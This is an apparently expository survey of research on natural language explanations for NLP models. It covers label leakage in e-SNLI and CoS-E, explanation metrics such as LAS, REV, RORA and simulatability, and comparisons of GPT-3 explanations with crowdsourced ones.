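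A few explanations from the new task help a lot. In *Few-Shot Out-of-Domain Transfer Learning of Natural Language Explanations*, Yordanov, Kocijan and colleagues (2021) combined e-SNLI with 50 explanations from each of two other tasks. In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two names fits a gap in a sentence, and in ComVE, it picks which of two statements makes no sense. The researchers gave T5-Base all the labels for both tasks. The table compares three ways of training it. People scored the explanations for correctly answered items from 0 to 100.

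| Training | WinoGrande accuracy | WinoGrande explanations | ComVE accuracy | ComVE explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, then the new task's labels | 60.2% | 8.7 | 85.7% | 28.9 |
| The new task's labels, then its 50 explanations | 59.7% | 34.7 | 87.8% | 31.4 |
| e-SNLI, then the new task's labels, then its 50 explanations | 58.2% | 41.9 | 86.5% | 48.5 |

For WinoGrande, 50 relevant explanations helped far more than the half million in e-SNLI, though combining them worked best. The order of training also mattered. When Yordanov and colleagues mixed the 50 explanations with thousands of WinoGrande examples that had only labels, the scores fell below 30, worse than without e-SNLI. None of this made the answers more accurate, and many of the explanations people accepted were trivial. On ComVE, the correct ones just repeated the sensible statement or negated the nonsensical one.

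Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) later extended this to many more datasets in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned about 700 versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B to answer and explain, using either up to 128 examples per label or a full dataset. They then tested the models on 19 datasets not used in training, which covered NLI, checking claims against evidence, and finding statements in a summary that its source doesn't support.

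Models trained on a few hundred explained examples wrote explanations about as good as those from models trained on a full dataset, and sometimes much better. People gave OLMo's explanations an average score of 0.64 out of 1 when it trained on 128 e-SNLI examples per label, but only 0.41 when it trained on all of e-SNLI. Yang and colleagues suspect that the longer training made OLMo lose some of its more general abilities. T5's explanations scored 0.68 whether it trained on 64 carefully chosen examples per label or on the full dataset.

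Which dataset the examples came from made more difference than how they were chosen. Yang and colleagues compared e-SNLI with e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. With 128 training examples per label, OLMo's average F1, a measure of how well it predicted the labels, was 55.7 after training on e-SNLI and 63.2 after training on e-FEVER. But the datasets differ in their labels and texts as well as their explanations, and every model learned to write explanations, so e-FEVER's advantage may have nothing to do with its explanations. Its passages are about three times as long as e-SNLI's, which may better prepare a model to check claims and summaries against long documents.

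## Do the explanations give away the answer?

Human explanations help a model far more when it reads them than when it learns to write them. Much of this difference probably comes from label leakage, where an explanation's wording reveals the answer even to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

### Three examples

The simplest way for an explanation to give away the answer is to name it. In one CommonsenseQA item, the question is where someone packing for a long hike puts his food. The choices are "recycling center", "house" and "backpack", and the CoS-E explanation is "Backpacks are used on hikes." A reader could pick the answer from the explanation and the choices without seeing the question. Paraphrasing the answer reveals it almost as well, as in the hamburger example, where the explanation has "a good time" and the answer is "have fun".

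In NLI, an explanation's sentence pattern can be enough to reveal the label. A made-up example is "Just because a man is outdoors doesn't mean he is in a park." The label is almost certainly neutral, and that would still be clear with every noun blanked out.

Other explanations supply knowledge without revealing the answer. In one example, the question is what would not be true of a basketball that has a hole in it but keeps its shape. The answer is "full of air", and the explanation is "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." A reader who has the question can work out the answer from this explanation, but a reader who sees only the explanation and the answer choices could just as well pick "punctured". In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) counted this explanation as not leaking the answer, although the word "air" is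 a hint.

### Why people's explanations leak

Leakage follows almost directly from how researchers collected the explanations. The workers knew the answer and had to justify it, and the natural way to do that is to talk about it, as in the sentence about backpacks. Someone who had to work out the answer would start from the hike, think about what hikers carry, and get to the backpack last. Rajani and colleagues found that 58% of the explanations in CoS-E version 1.0 contained the correct answer. Only 23% had no word in common with any of the choices.

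An e-SNLI explanation can reveal the label without naming it, because each label tends to call for its own kind of sentence. People justify entailment by writing that X is a type of Y or that X implies Y, and neutral by writing that X doesn't imply Y. Nobody gave the workers these patterns, which Camburu describes as a natural consequence of the task and the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that even after workers rewrote the uninformative explanations, the dataset largely follows 28 templates, each tied to one label. They don't think this makes the explanations bad. If the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis an animal, the explanation needs to say that a dog is a type of animal.

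The e-SNLI instructions probably made the leakage worse by asking for explanations that make sense without the sentence pair. "A woman is a person" could explain either an entailment or a contradiction. Camburu and colleagues point out that, for the contradiction, a worker could also write that there can't be no person in the park if a woman is there. This explanation makes more sense on its own, but it also gives away the label.

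### How much they leak

To measure how much explanations give away the answer, researchers train a model to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained T5-Base this way on human-written explanations. For CoS-E, they also gave the model the answer choices.

| Dataset | Question or sentence pair only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
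| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.8% | 68.6% | 80.8% |

On all three datasets, T5 did better with the explanation and no question than with the question and no explanation. On e-SNLI, adding the premise and hypothesis to the explanation raised its score by only one point.

The explanations in version 1.11 leak the answer less than those in version 1.0, but this doesn't mean they are better. Many of them can't reveal the answer because they have nothing to do with the question.

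Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of e-SNLI explanations and 85% of those in CoS-E version 1.0 leak the answer. These figures nearly match the explanation-only accuracies, but they aren't independent confirmation, because Hase and colleagues also counted an explanation as leaking if a T5 model could name the answer from it alone. This method counts lucky guesses as leaks. If the model guesses at random among the three choices in CoS-E version 1.0 whenever an explanation reveals nothing, 84.8% accuracy corresponds to a leakage rate of about 77%. The same correction gives about 61% for version 1.11, which has five choices, and barely changes the e-SNLI figure.

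T5 also misses some leaks. Three of the researchers tried to name the answers to 600 items, using explanations written by people and by their own model. They agreed with T5 about whether the explanation leaked the answer in 78% of cases. They could name the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had counted as not leaking.

Rajani and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess the answer from a CoS-E explanation without seeing the question. The workers were right 52% of the time, while a BERT model trained for the task was right 84.5% of the time. The model had seen thousands of these explanations and could learn how their writers tended to phrase things. A model can therefore exploit leaks that a reader might not notice.

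### The CoS-E "oracle"

The same leakage explains the highest score that Rajani and colleagues reported on CommonsenseQA. BERT got 63.8% of the version 1.0 development questions right without explanations and 89.8% with a human explanation in the input during both training and testing. The people who wrote those explanations had been told the answers. Rajani and colleagues called the 89.8% an oracle result, meaning an upper limit that depends on information no real system would have. They acknowledged that it was unfair and used it only to show how much an explanation could contribute.

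Most of the explanations' contribution doesn't depend on the question. BERT scored 84.5% from explanations alone, only about five points below the oracle. It did much worse when given the words workers had highlighted in the question instead of explanations, scoring 70.0% with the rest of the question and 53.0% without it. Those words come from the question, so they are less likely to include the answer.

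Rajani and colleagues also tried BERT with only the explanations that shared no word with any answer choice. It scored 67.6%, 3.8 points above the baseline. They took this as evidence that explanations help by more than naming an answer, but the evidence is weak. If the test covered only the roughly 220 questions with such explanations, the gain could easily be chance. An explanation can also give away the answer without using any word from the choices. The hamburger explanation does this, and so does "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking", for which the answer is "slurred speech".

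### Knowledge, or just the answer?

Sun and colleagues separated two things that an explanation can do: reveal the answer, and provide background knowledge that helps someone understand it. They showed crowd workers 120 questions with their answers and both the CoS-E and ECQA explanations. The workers found background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. They thought that 83.3% of the ECQA explanations and 43.3% of the CoS-E ones leaked. (The paper's abstract and introduction give other percentages for background knowledge, which match neither each other nor the table of results.)

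The workers often disagreed about leakage, so Sun and colleagues also tested it indirectly. They hid 100 questions and had workers guess the answer from the explanation, with "can't say" as an option. Workers guessed correctly from 78% of the ECQA explanations and 43% of the CoS-E ones, and this time they agreed closely.

To test whether the explanations added background knowledge, the researchers wrote empty ones that turned the question and answer into a statement. For a question about where a human can find clothes that aren't pants, the empty explanation was "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." Workers then chose which explanation they would give to a child or a foreigner who lacked the necessary knowledge. They preferred ECQA's explanation for 73% of the questions and the empty one for 9%. For CoS-E, they rejected both 92% of the time and chose the empty explanation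 slightly more often than the real one (5% versus 3%).

One of the researchers then sorted all 1,221 explanations in the version 1.11 development set, and three others checked a sample of 100. About half of the explanations leaked the answer. Only 141, or 11.5%, added any background knowledge, and most of those also leaked the answer. The table gives the counts and the accuracy of T5-Base when its test input included the explanation.

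| Kind of explanation | Number | T5 trained without explanations | T5 trained with 5% of the explanations | T5 trained with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no leak | 59 | 40.7% | 59.9% | 71.2% |
| Knowledge and leak | 82 | 46.3% | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Leak, no knowledge | 547 | 46.8% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0% | 54.7% | 58.0% |

After T5 had trained on some explanations, leaked answers helped it far more than knowledge did. It did about equally well on explanations that leaked the answer whether or not they also taught anything. For example, "Discount shop retail shop" leaks the answer to a question about where to find a cheap book but teaches nothing.

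Sun and colleagues' main claim is that training with only 5% of the explanations improves performance by a relative 47% on CoS-E and 57% on ECQA, after controlling for leakage. On CoS-E, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 59.9% (top row of the table), which is 19 percentage points, or about 11 of 59 questions. On ECQA, it rose from 55.0% to 86.4%, or 31 points.

The baseline makes both gains look larger than they are. It is a T5 model trained without explanations but given one with every test question, which seems to have lowered its accuracy. The same model got 57.0% right overall when given only the questions. With the 5% training, accuracy also rose by almost nine points on questions whose explanations contained neither a leak nor any knowledge, such as "This word is most relevant". These explanations can't have helped T5 find the answer, so it must have learned to handle the extra text. A similar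 effect could account for nearly half of the 19-point gain.

The control for leakage in ECQA was also incomplete. Sun and colleagues noticed that every ECQA explanation starts with the correct choice and then goes through the wrong ones, so a model can find the answer from the order alone. A T5 trained on 5% of the explanations in their original order scored 93.9% on explanations in that order, but 76.7% on explanations with shuffled sentences. For their main ECQA result, they shuffled the sentences in both training and testing. But the shuffled explanations still state that the other choices are wrong, and T5 scored 96.6% when trained on the full set of them.

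None of these gains carried over to questions without explanations. When Sun and colleagues left explanations out of the test, every model trained with them scored below 57.0%. Accuracy fell to 48.2% after training with all the CoS-E explanations and to 38.1% after training with all the shuffled ECQA explanations. The models had learned to depend on explanations, which a real user's question wouldn't include.

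The best evidence that knowledge helps even when it doesn't give away the answer comes from QuaRTz, a dataset of two-choice questions about how quantities relate. One question is whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks. The accompanying statement is that denser substances weigh more for the same volume. The dataset's designers made sure that these general statements don't reveal the answer. T5 scored 70.9% without the statements and 81.5% with them in both training and testing. But this gain required statements for the whole training set. With statements for only 5% of the training questions, T5 scored 67.9%.

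### When leakage does harm

Readers should object to an explanation that teaches them nothing, but they have little reason to mind one that leaks the answer, since a good argument normally implies its conclusion. Sun and colleagues write that leakage does not make an explanation less useful to people, and Hase and colleagues don't consider it a sign of a bad explanation either. *RORA* (2024) is more critical, arguing that leaks tend to be repetitive and make the answer easier to predict without explaining anything. That description fits the 547 explanations that Sun and colleagues classified as leaking the answer and teaching nothing, but not the 82 that leak the answer and also teach something.

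Training on explanations that leak the answer can hurt a model's performance. One T5 model, for example, learned to rely on human explanations and then did badly with generated ones.

Training newer models on reasoning written to fit a known answer does similar harm. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had the model Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 math problems in two ways. In one, it saw only the problem. In the other, it also saw the answer and had to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with the correct answer and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. On a test of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written from the problem alone scored 95.1%, and the other copy scored 78.9%.

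Most of the loss came from stating the answer early. Lee and colleagues took the 438 solutions that gave the answer near the beginning, deleted the line where it first appeared, and trained again. This recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost because of those solutions. Seeing the answer did little harm by itself, since the loss was about one point when the answer was visible but the instruction was neutral.

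The annotators who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E were given the answer and asked to justify it, much like the model that had to justify a given answer. Training on such explanations may do less harm for commonsense questions, though. Lee and colleagues found no measurable drop in performance on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which require little step-by-step derivation.

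Asking the writer to hide the answer doesn't solve the problem. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried this with a language model that could see the answer. Its reasoning then contained fewer words from the answer, but its choice of each next word depended more on the answer. They suggest the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Having the model first outline the steps in abstract terms, such as "calculate the ratio", worked better.

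Leakage also distorts evaluation. If researchers judge an explanation by how well someone can predict the answer from it, an explanation that restates the answer scores high, so some metrics correct for leakage. Human ratings have a milder form of the same problem. In Hase and colleagues' study, crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale. T5's success at naming the answer from the explanation alone predicted their ratings better than its success when it also had the question. Correcting for leakage requires detecting it, which is still hard. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests how much one model's reasoning helps another and withholds credit when the reasoning has already revealed the answer. Its leak detectors had F1 scores of 0.82 on math problems, 0.75 on science questions and 0.70 on law school admission questions, where 1 is perfect.

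## How can the quality of an explanation be measured?

### Comparing with human explanations

BLEU scores a generated explanation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with one that a person wrote. On e-SNLI, human explanations scored about 22, and so did those of the joint network by Camburu and colleagues, which were mostly wrong. Their pipeline with attention scored 27.6, higher than the human explanations, though over a third of its explanations were wrong.

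BLEU is a poor measure of an explanation's quality because it scores overlap in wording, which can be high even when the meaning is wrong. In the example of the adult with the stick, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is empty-handed" would score very well, since it only drops the word "not". A correct explanation in different words would score badly. Hase and colleagues also point out that when the model chooses a different answer from people, BLEU gives a higher score to an explanation that supports the people's answer, even though it should explain the model's.

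BLEU scores on CoS-E are close to meaningless. When Narang and colleagues wrote some explanations themselves, these scored 0.51 against the dataset's explanations, while WT5-11B scored 5.17. The researchers attribute their low score mainly to the nonsensical explanations in CoS-E, and suspect that the model had learned some of the dataset's quirks.

The WT5 paper relied more on human judgment than on automatic scores. For each dataset, five crowd workers judged each of 100 explanations, and a majority vote determined whether it was acceptable. The workers accepted more of WT5-11B's explanations than of the dataset's own on both e-SNLI (90% against 78%) and CoS-E (30% against 16%).

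Gaps of 12 and 14 points on 100 items are probably not due to chance, so people found the model's explanations more convincing. But such ratings measure only plausibility, and they depend on who is judging. Workers rejected 22% of the e-SNLI explanations, whereas the dataset's creators had estimated an error rate of about 10%.

### Simulatability

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer. The observer can be a person or another model. It first predicts the answer from the input *x* alone, then from *x* together with the explanation *ê*. Write 1[ŷ | x, ê] for a quantity that is 1 if the observer correctly predicts the model's answer *ŷ*, and 0 if not. The explanation's effect is then

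1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x],

which is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. The target is the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Subtracting the second term deals with questions so easy that the observer needs no explanation. It does nothing about label leakage, which makes the prediction trivial. Hase and colleagues therefore proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). They sort the explanations by whether the observer can name the model's answer from the explanation alone, average the effect within each group, and then average the two groups with equal weight:

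LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]), over the n₀ explanations that don't leak

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]), over the n₁ explanations that do

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Take a made-up set of 100 explanations, 90 of which leak.

| Group | Explanations | Correct predictions without them | Correct predictions with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 72 | 90 | 20 points |
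| Not leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 78 | 95 | 17 points |

The raw gain is 17 points, but LAS is (20 − 10)/2 = 5 points. The explanations improve predictions when they reveal the answer and slightly worsen them otherwise. Each explanation in the small group counts nine times as much as one in the large group, so one more correct prediction in the small group would double LAS to 10.

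Hase and colleagues trained T5-Base, the observer, to predict the model's answers. During training they hid either the input or the explanation at random. Without this hiding, the observer relied too heavily on explanations and predicted poorly without them, which would have made every explanation look useful.

### What LAS showed, and how far to trust it

The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It also gives the observer's plain accuracy when it had both the input and the explanation. The e-SNLI models were trained on a tenth of the data.

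| Source of explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E v1.0 | Accuracy, e-SNLI | Accuracy, CoS-E v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| MT-RE (answer and explanation in separate runs) | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| MT-RA (answer, then explanation) | 4.3 ± 4.1 | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 99.97% | 92.3% |
| ST-RE (CAGE's design) | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 93.9% | 82.2% |
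| ST-RA (one explanation per answer) | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 99.8% | 88.5% |

ST-RA comes close to the human explanations on both datasets. Within each pair of designs, the one that explains a particular answer (RA) does better than the one that writes its explanation without an answer (RE). MT-RE does worst because its non-leaking explanations tend to mislead the observer. The adjustment matters most for MT-RA on CoS-E. The observer is more accurate there with MT-RA's explanations than with any others, including the human ones, but MT-RA's LAS is about zero.

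LAS scores are not very stable. Across three training runs, MT-RE's LAS on e-SNLI was −15.8, −5.6 and −4.7. With RoBERTa-Large as the observer, the human e-SNLI explanations scored −1.1 instead of 4.3. Only about 3% of those explanations don't leak the label, so half of the score depends on roughly 300 of the 9,824 test items.

Three of the researchers replaced T5 as the observer on 600 items. Their results correlated less with T5's for an explanation's effect (rank correlation 0.29) than for leakage (0.53). The effect, scored as −1, 0 or 1, was the same for the researchers and T5 on 59% of the items, compared with about 49% expected by chance. Often an explanation that corrected T5's prediction made no difference to a person, who could already predict the answer from the question. LAS with a model as observer is therefore a rough guide to what would help a human reader.

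The crowd ratings rose with leakage but not with LAS. Leaking explanations averaged 2.58 out of 5 on CoS-E, compared with 2.44 for the others, and 3.21 on e-SNLI, compared with 3.02. But explanations that corrected T5's prediction were rated no higher than those that left it unchanged. The instructions asked workers to rate how well each explanation supported the answer, and an explanation that names the answer seems to support it well.

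Hase and colleagues then tried to train models to write better explanations by this standard. They rewarded a model when the observer could predict its answer from the input and explanation together, and penalized it when the explanation alone was enough to predict it. On CoS-E, this cut MT-RA's leakage from 86% to 75%. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1 for MT-RE on e-SNLI.

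### Is a restated answer a good explanation?

Another weakness of LAS is that explanations in the leaking group still get full credit for naming the answer, although the metric prevents them from dominating the average. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh. The sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" supports the answer without explaining it. On ECQA, such sentences got high LAS scores.

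REV measures what an explanation adds to a sentence of this kind. For each item, a program combines the question and answer into a vacuous explanation *b*. One T5 model, *g′*, learns to predict the answer from *b* alone. Another, *g*, learns to predict it from *b* and the real explanation *r*. The score is the gain in the log probability of the answer *y*:

REV(x, y, r) = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

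A positive REV score means the explanation adds support for the answer, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it supports a different answer. Human explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E v1.11 and 0.08 on e-SNLI. If the logarithms are natural, an ECQA explanation typically multiplied the probability of the answer by about 2.2. On 230 ECQA questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges, while LAS swapped the bottom two.

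Chen and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to explanations that follow templates and contain no reasoning. A simpler possibility is that their vacuous sentences already give away the label. For one pair, the sentence is "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", which reveals that the label is entailment. *RORA* makes the general objection that if the vacuous sentence *b* settles the answer, almost no uncertainty is left for the explanation *r* to remove, so even an excellent explanation scores near zero.

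REV also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and it can give a high score to a good defense of a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues used it to score step-by-step reasoning by GPT-3 and LaMDA on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but GPT-3 had the lower average REV score, 0.92 compared with 0.99.

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, start from the opposite premise. They test metrics that measure the consistency between an explanation and the model's answer, and nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. So they use the bare answer as a reference explanation whose score they know should be high. Each metric has the form

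Φ(r) = accuracy of H given x and r − accuracy of G given x,

where *G* and *H* are observers trained separately, without and with the explanation. A good metric should pass three tests:

1. It gives the bare answer a higher score than any other explanation.
2. The score barely changes when a paraphrase replaces the answer, and changes a lot when something with a different meaning does.
3. The bare answer scores about the same whether the model is accurate or not.

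None of the four metrics compared did best on all three tests. Observers that started from random weights, without pre-training on ordinary text, did best overall on the first and third. With pre-trained observers, the bare answer's score on e-SNLI differed by 33 points between items the model got right and items it got wrong. Without pre-training, the difference was only 2 points. A pre-trained observer can solve most of the easy items without an explanation, so an explanation can add little.

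The same fact makes one of their results look better than it is. The bare answer's score on e-SNLI fell from 54.8 with untrained observers to 9.1 with pre-trained ones, but the pre-trained observers already predict about 91% of the answers, so they can't gain much more than 9 points.

Chan and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of people's earlier training. They shifted every letter of 50 CoS-E questions by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and five people had to learn to predict the model's answers from patterns in the text. The bare answer raised their accuracy by 72 points, compared with 52 when other questions were in plain English. We can probably learn little about an explanation's value to readers from its value to people who can't read it. Chan and colleagues conclude that research should move beyond such metrics, since the bare answer gets the top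 score but contains very little information about anyone's reasoning.

*RORA* tries to discount the leak and keep the rest of the explanation:

1. A small, weak model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The words it relies on most count as leaks, since such a model is unlikely to have learned any real reasoning.
2. A T5 model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, which produces versions of the explanation whose leaks point in different directions.
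3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it to rely only on what works equally well in each of them.

If *p*_Φ is this evaluator and *p*_Θ is a model that sees only the question, the score is

S(r) = log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x),

averaged over the test items. The table compares scores on the CommonsenseQA questions that ECQA and CoS-E v1.11 explain. Each row has its own scale, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

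| Metric | ECQA explanation | CoS-E explanation | Question and answer as a statement | Bare restatement of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.198 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
| REV | 0.284 | 0.128 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| RORA | 1.30 | 0.398 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

LAS ranks the restated answer first and the ECQA explanation third, while REV and RORA reverse the two. Adding a restated answer to the ECQA explanation hardly changes its RORA score (1.33). LAS can't be computed if every explanation leaks the answer, because its group of non-leaking explanations is then empty.

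RORA probably doesn't remove every leak. ECQA explanations also reveal the answer by discussing the correct choice first, and RORA, which looks for telltale words, isn't designed to catch that. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, RORA's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments, compared with 0.05 for REV. The judges rated how much an explanation added beyond the question and answer. Both metrics are meant to measure the same thing, so a correlation of 0.36 is still modest.

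Length complicates comparisons between datasets. REV and RORA both build on the amount of usable information in an explanation. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) measured this quantity in seven other datasets and found a correlation of 0.895 with the explanations' average length. Longer explanations may well contain more usable information, but ECQA's are seven times as long as CoS-E's, so ECQA's higher scores don't show that its explanations are better sentence for sentence.

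### Usefulness and faithfulness

REV and RORA measure how much an explanation helps a separate model, the observer, predict a given answer. So does a variant of simulatability by Wiegreffe and colleagues, in which the observer predicts the gold answer. None of these provides evidence of faithfulness, because the model that wrote the explanation plays no part in the test. LAS comes closer, since the observer predicts that model's own answers. But it predicts them for the same inputs the explanations are about, and a made-up justification can help it do this as much as a true one.

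In the example of the man inspecting a uniform, the model's answer depends only on the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis, but its explanation about the uniform still helps an observer predict "contradiction", so LAS rewards it. If the premise were instead about a man snoring in bed, an observer who believed the explanation would expect the model to answer "entailment", but it would still answer "contradiction". Detecting this problem requires testing the model on a related input.

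Newer metrics use such tests, mostly on other datasets. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give an observer the model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and ask what the model will say about a similar patient. Because the observer already has the first answer, an explanation gains nothing by leaking it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

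NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much an explanation improves observers' predictions of a model's answers, as a share of the largest possible improvement. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% therefore gives an NSG of 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those by other models that had given the same answers, which suggests that they contain some information about the model. But for 5% to 15% of the items, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

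A gain on related inputs can still come from general knowledge of the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict three models' answers to a second question about the same passage. Explanations written after the first answer added 3 to 4 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning written before it added 18 to 24. Llama's reasoning added 24 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's own answers and an average of 18 when it predicted the other two models' answers, so most of the gain came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage.

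An observer's accuracy also depends on how often it makes a prediction. In one condition of *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised a GPT-3.5 observer's accuracy from 48% to 71%. The observer made a prediction for 62% of the questions without explanations and 94% with them, and about 76% of its predictions were right in both cases. The explanations may have helped with harder questions that it had skipped before, but they did not make its predictions more reliable.

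A metric called "faithfulness" does not necessarily measure faithfulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a "faithfulness" score with one component that checks whether a model's explanation answers questions the model wrote based on that explanation. An explanation could pass this check even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Using a large language model as the observer also brings back the two problems that LAS was meant to solve. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked such observers to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. Without explanations or examples, observers scored above 70% on several datasets because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations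 usually added little. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", the best-scoring explanations of their kind were ones that revealed which name belonged to which label.

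## Are prompted explanations from large language models better than crowdsourced ones?

In few-shot prompting, the user gives a large language model a few worked examples followed by a new item, and the model continues the pattern. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3 this way in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* and asked crowd workers to compare its explanations with those in the datasets.

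Each prompt had 8 to 24 examples, drawn from a pool of 115. An NLI example gave the premise, the hypothesis, the question "true, false, or neither?", the gold label, the word "why?" and an explanation. The new item came last and ended at "why?" so that GPT-3 would supply the explanation. For the premise that a dog carries an object in the snow and the hypothesis that the dog is asleep in its dog house, GPT-3 wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep."

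The label before "why?" in the prompt can be either the gold label or the model's own answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues used the gold label because, in early trials, they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. A model that explained its own answers would lose points for wrong answers as well as for bad explanations. Marasović and colleagues had avoided this problem by rating only the explanations of correct answers, but the items a model answers correctly may be easier to explain. Using the gold label also gives GPT-3 the correct answer, which the crowd workers had when they wrote their explanations.

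However, the comparison shows little about GPT-3's own decisions. GPT-3 got only 51% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI pairs right when it had to choose the answers itself. About half of its explanations were therefore for answers it would not have given, and raters found these about as acceptable as the rest.

### GPT-3 against the crowd workers

For each of 250 items per dataset, three workers saw the item, the gold label and two explanations, and chose the better explanation or called it a tie. At first, the worked examples in GPT-3's prompts came from the same dataset its explanations were compared against. The researchers then replaced them with explanations they had carefully written themselves. Finally, they added a filter that picked the best of five GPT-3 explanations.

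| Dataset | How GPT-3 was set up | Preferred the dataset's explanation | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E v1.11 | Dataset examples | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | Researchers' examples | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | Researchers' examples and filter | 2.9% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| ECQA | Dataset examples | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers' examples | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
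| ECQA | Researchers' examples and filter | 19.9% | 10.0% | 70.1% |
| e-SNLI | Dataset examples | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' examples and filter | 49.9% | 6.9% | 43.2% |

Much of GPT-3's lead over CoS-E reflects how bad CoS-E is. CoS-E and ECQA explain the same questions, and workers compared both with the same set of explanations, which GPT-3 wrote when prompted with the researchers' examples. They preferred GPT-3's explanations to CoS-E's 79% of the time, but to ECQA's only 46% of the time. On e-SNLI, the crowdsourced explanations stayed ahead throughout, though their lead shrank from 39 percentage points to 7.

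GPT-3's explanations for all three datasets improved between the first two rounds because Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote new examples for its prompt. GPT-3 imitates the examples it gets, and with CoS-E examples it even reproduced the phrase about rivers that "flow trough" valleys. But workers never compared GPT-3's explanations with the researchers' own, so GPT-3's may still have been worse than a careful writer's.

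The near tie with ECQA probably makes GPT-3's explanations look better than they are by comparison. The workers didn't see the wrong answer choices, because some CommonsenseQA questions have several defensible answers and the researchers wanted to avoid arguments about them. Much of an ECQA paragraph refutes those choices, which is of little use to a reader who can't see them.

### What the raters liked

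Other workers rated each explanation separately, and the table gives the average scores. Most scales run from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). For the amount of information, −1 means too little, 0 means enough and 1 means too much.

| Attribute | GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | CoS-E | ECQA | GPT-3, SNLI | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be judged true or false on its own | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Factual | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
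| Grammatical | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Adds new information | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Supports the answer | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Amount of information | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
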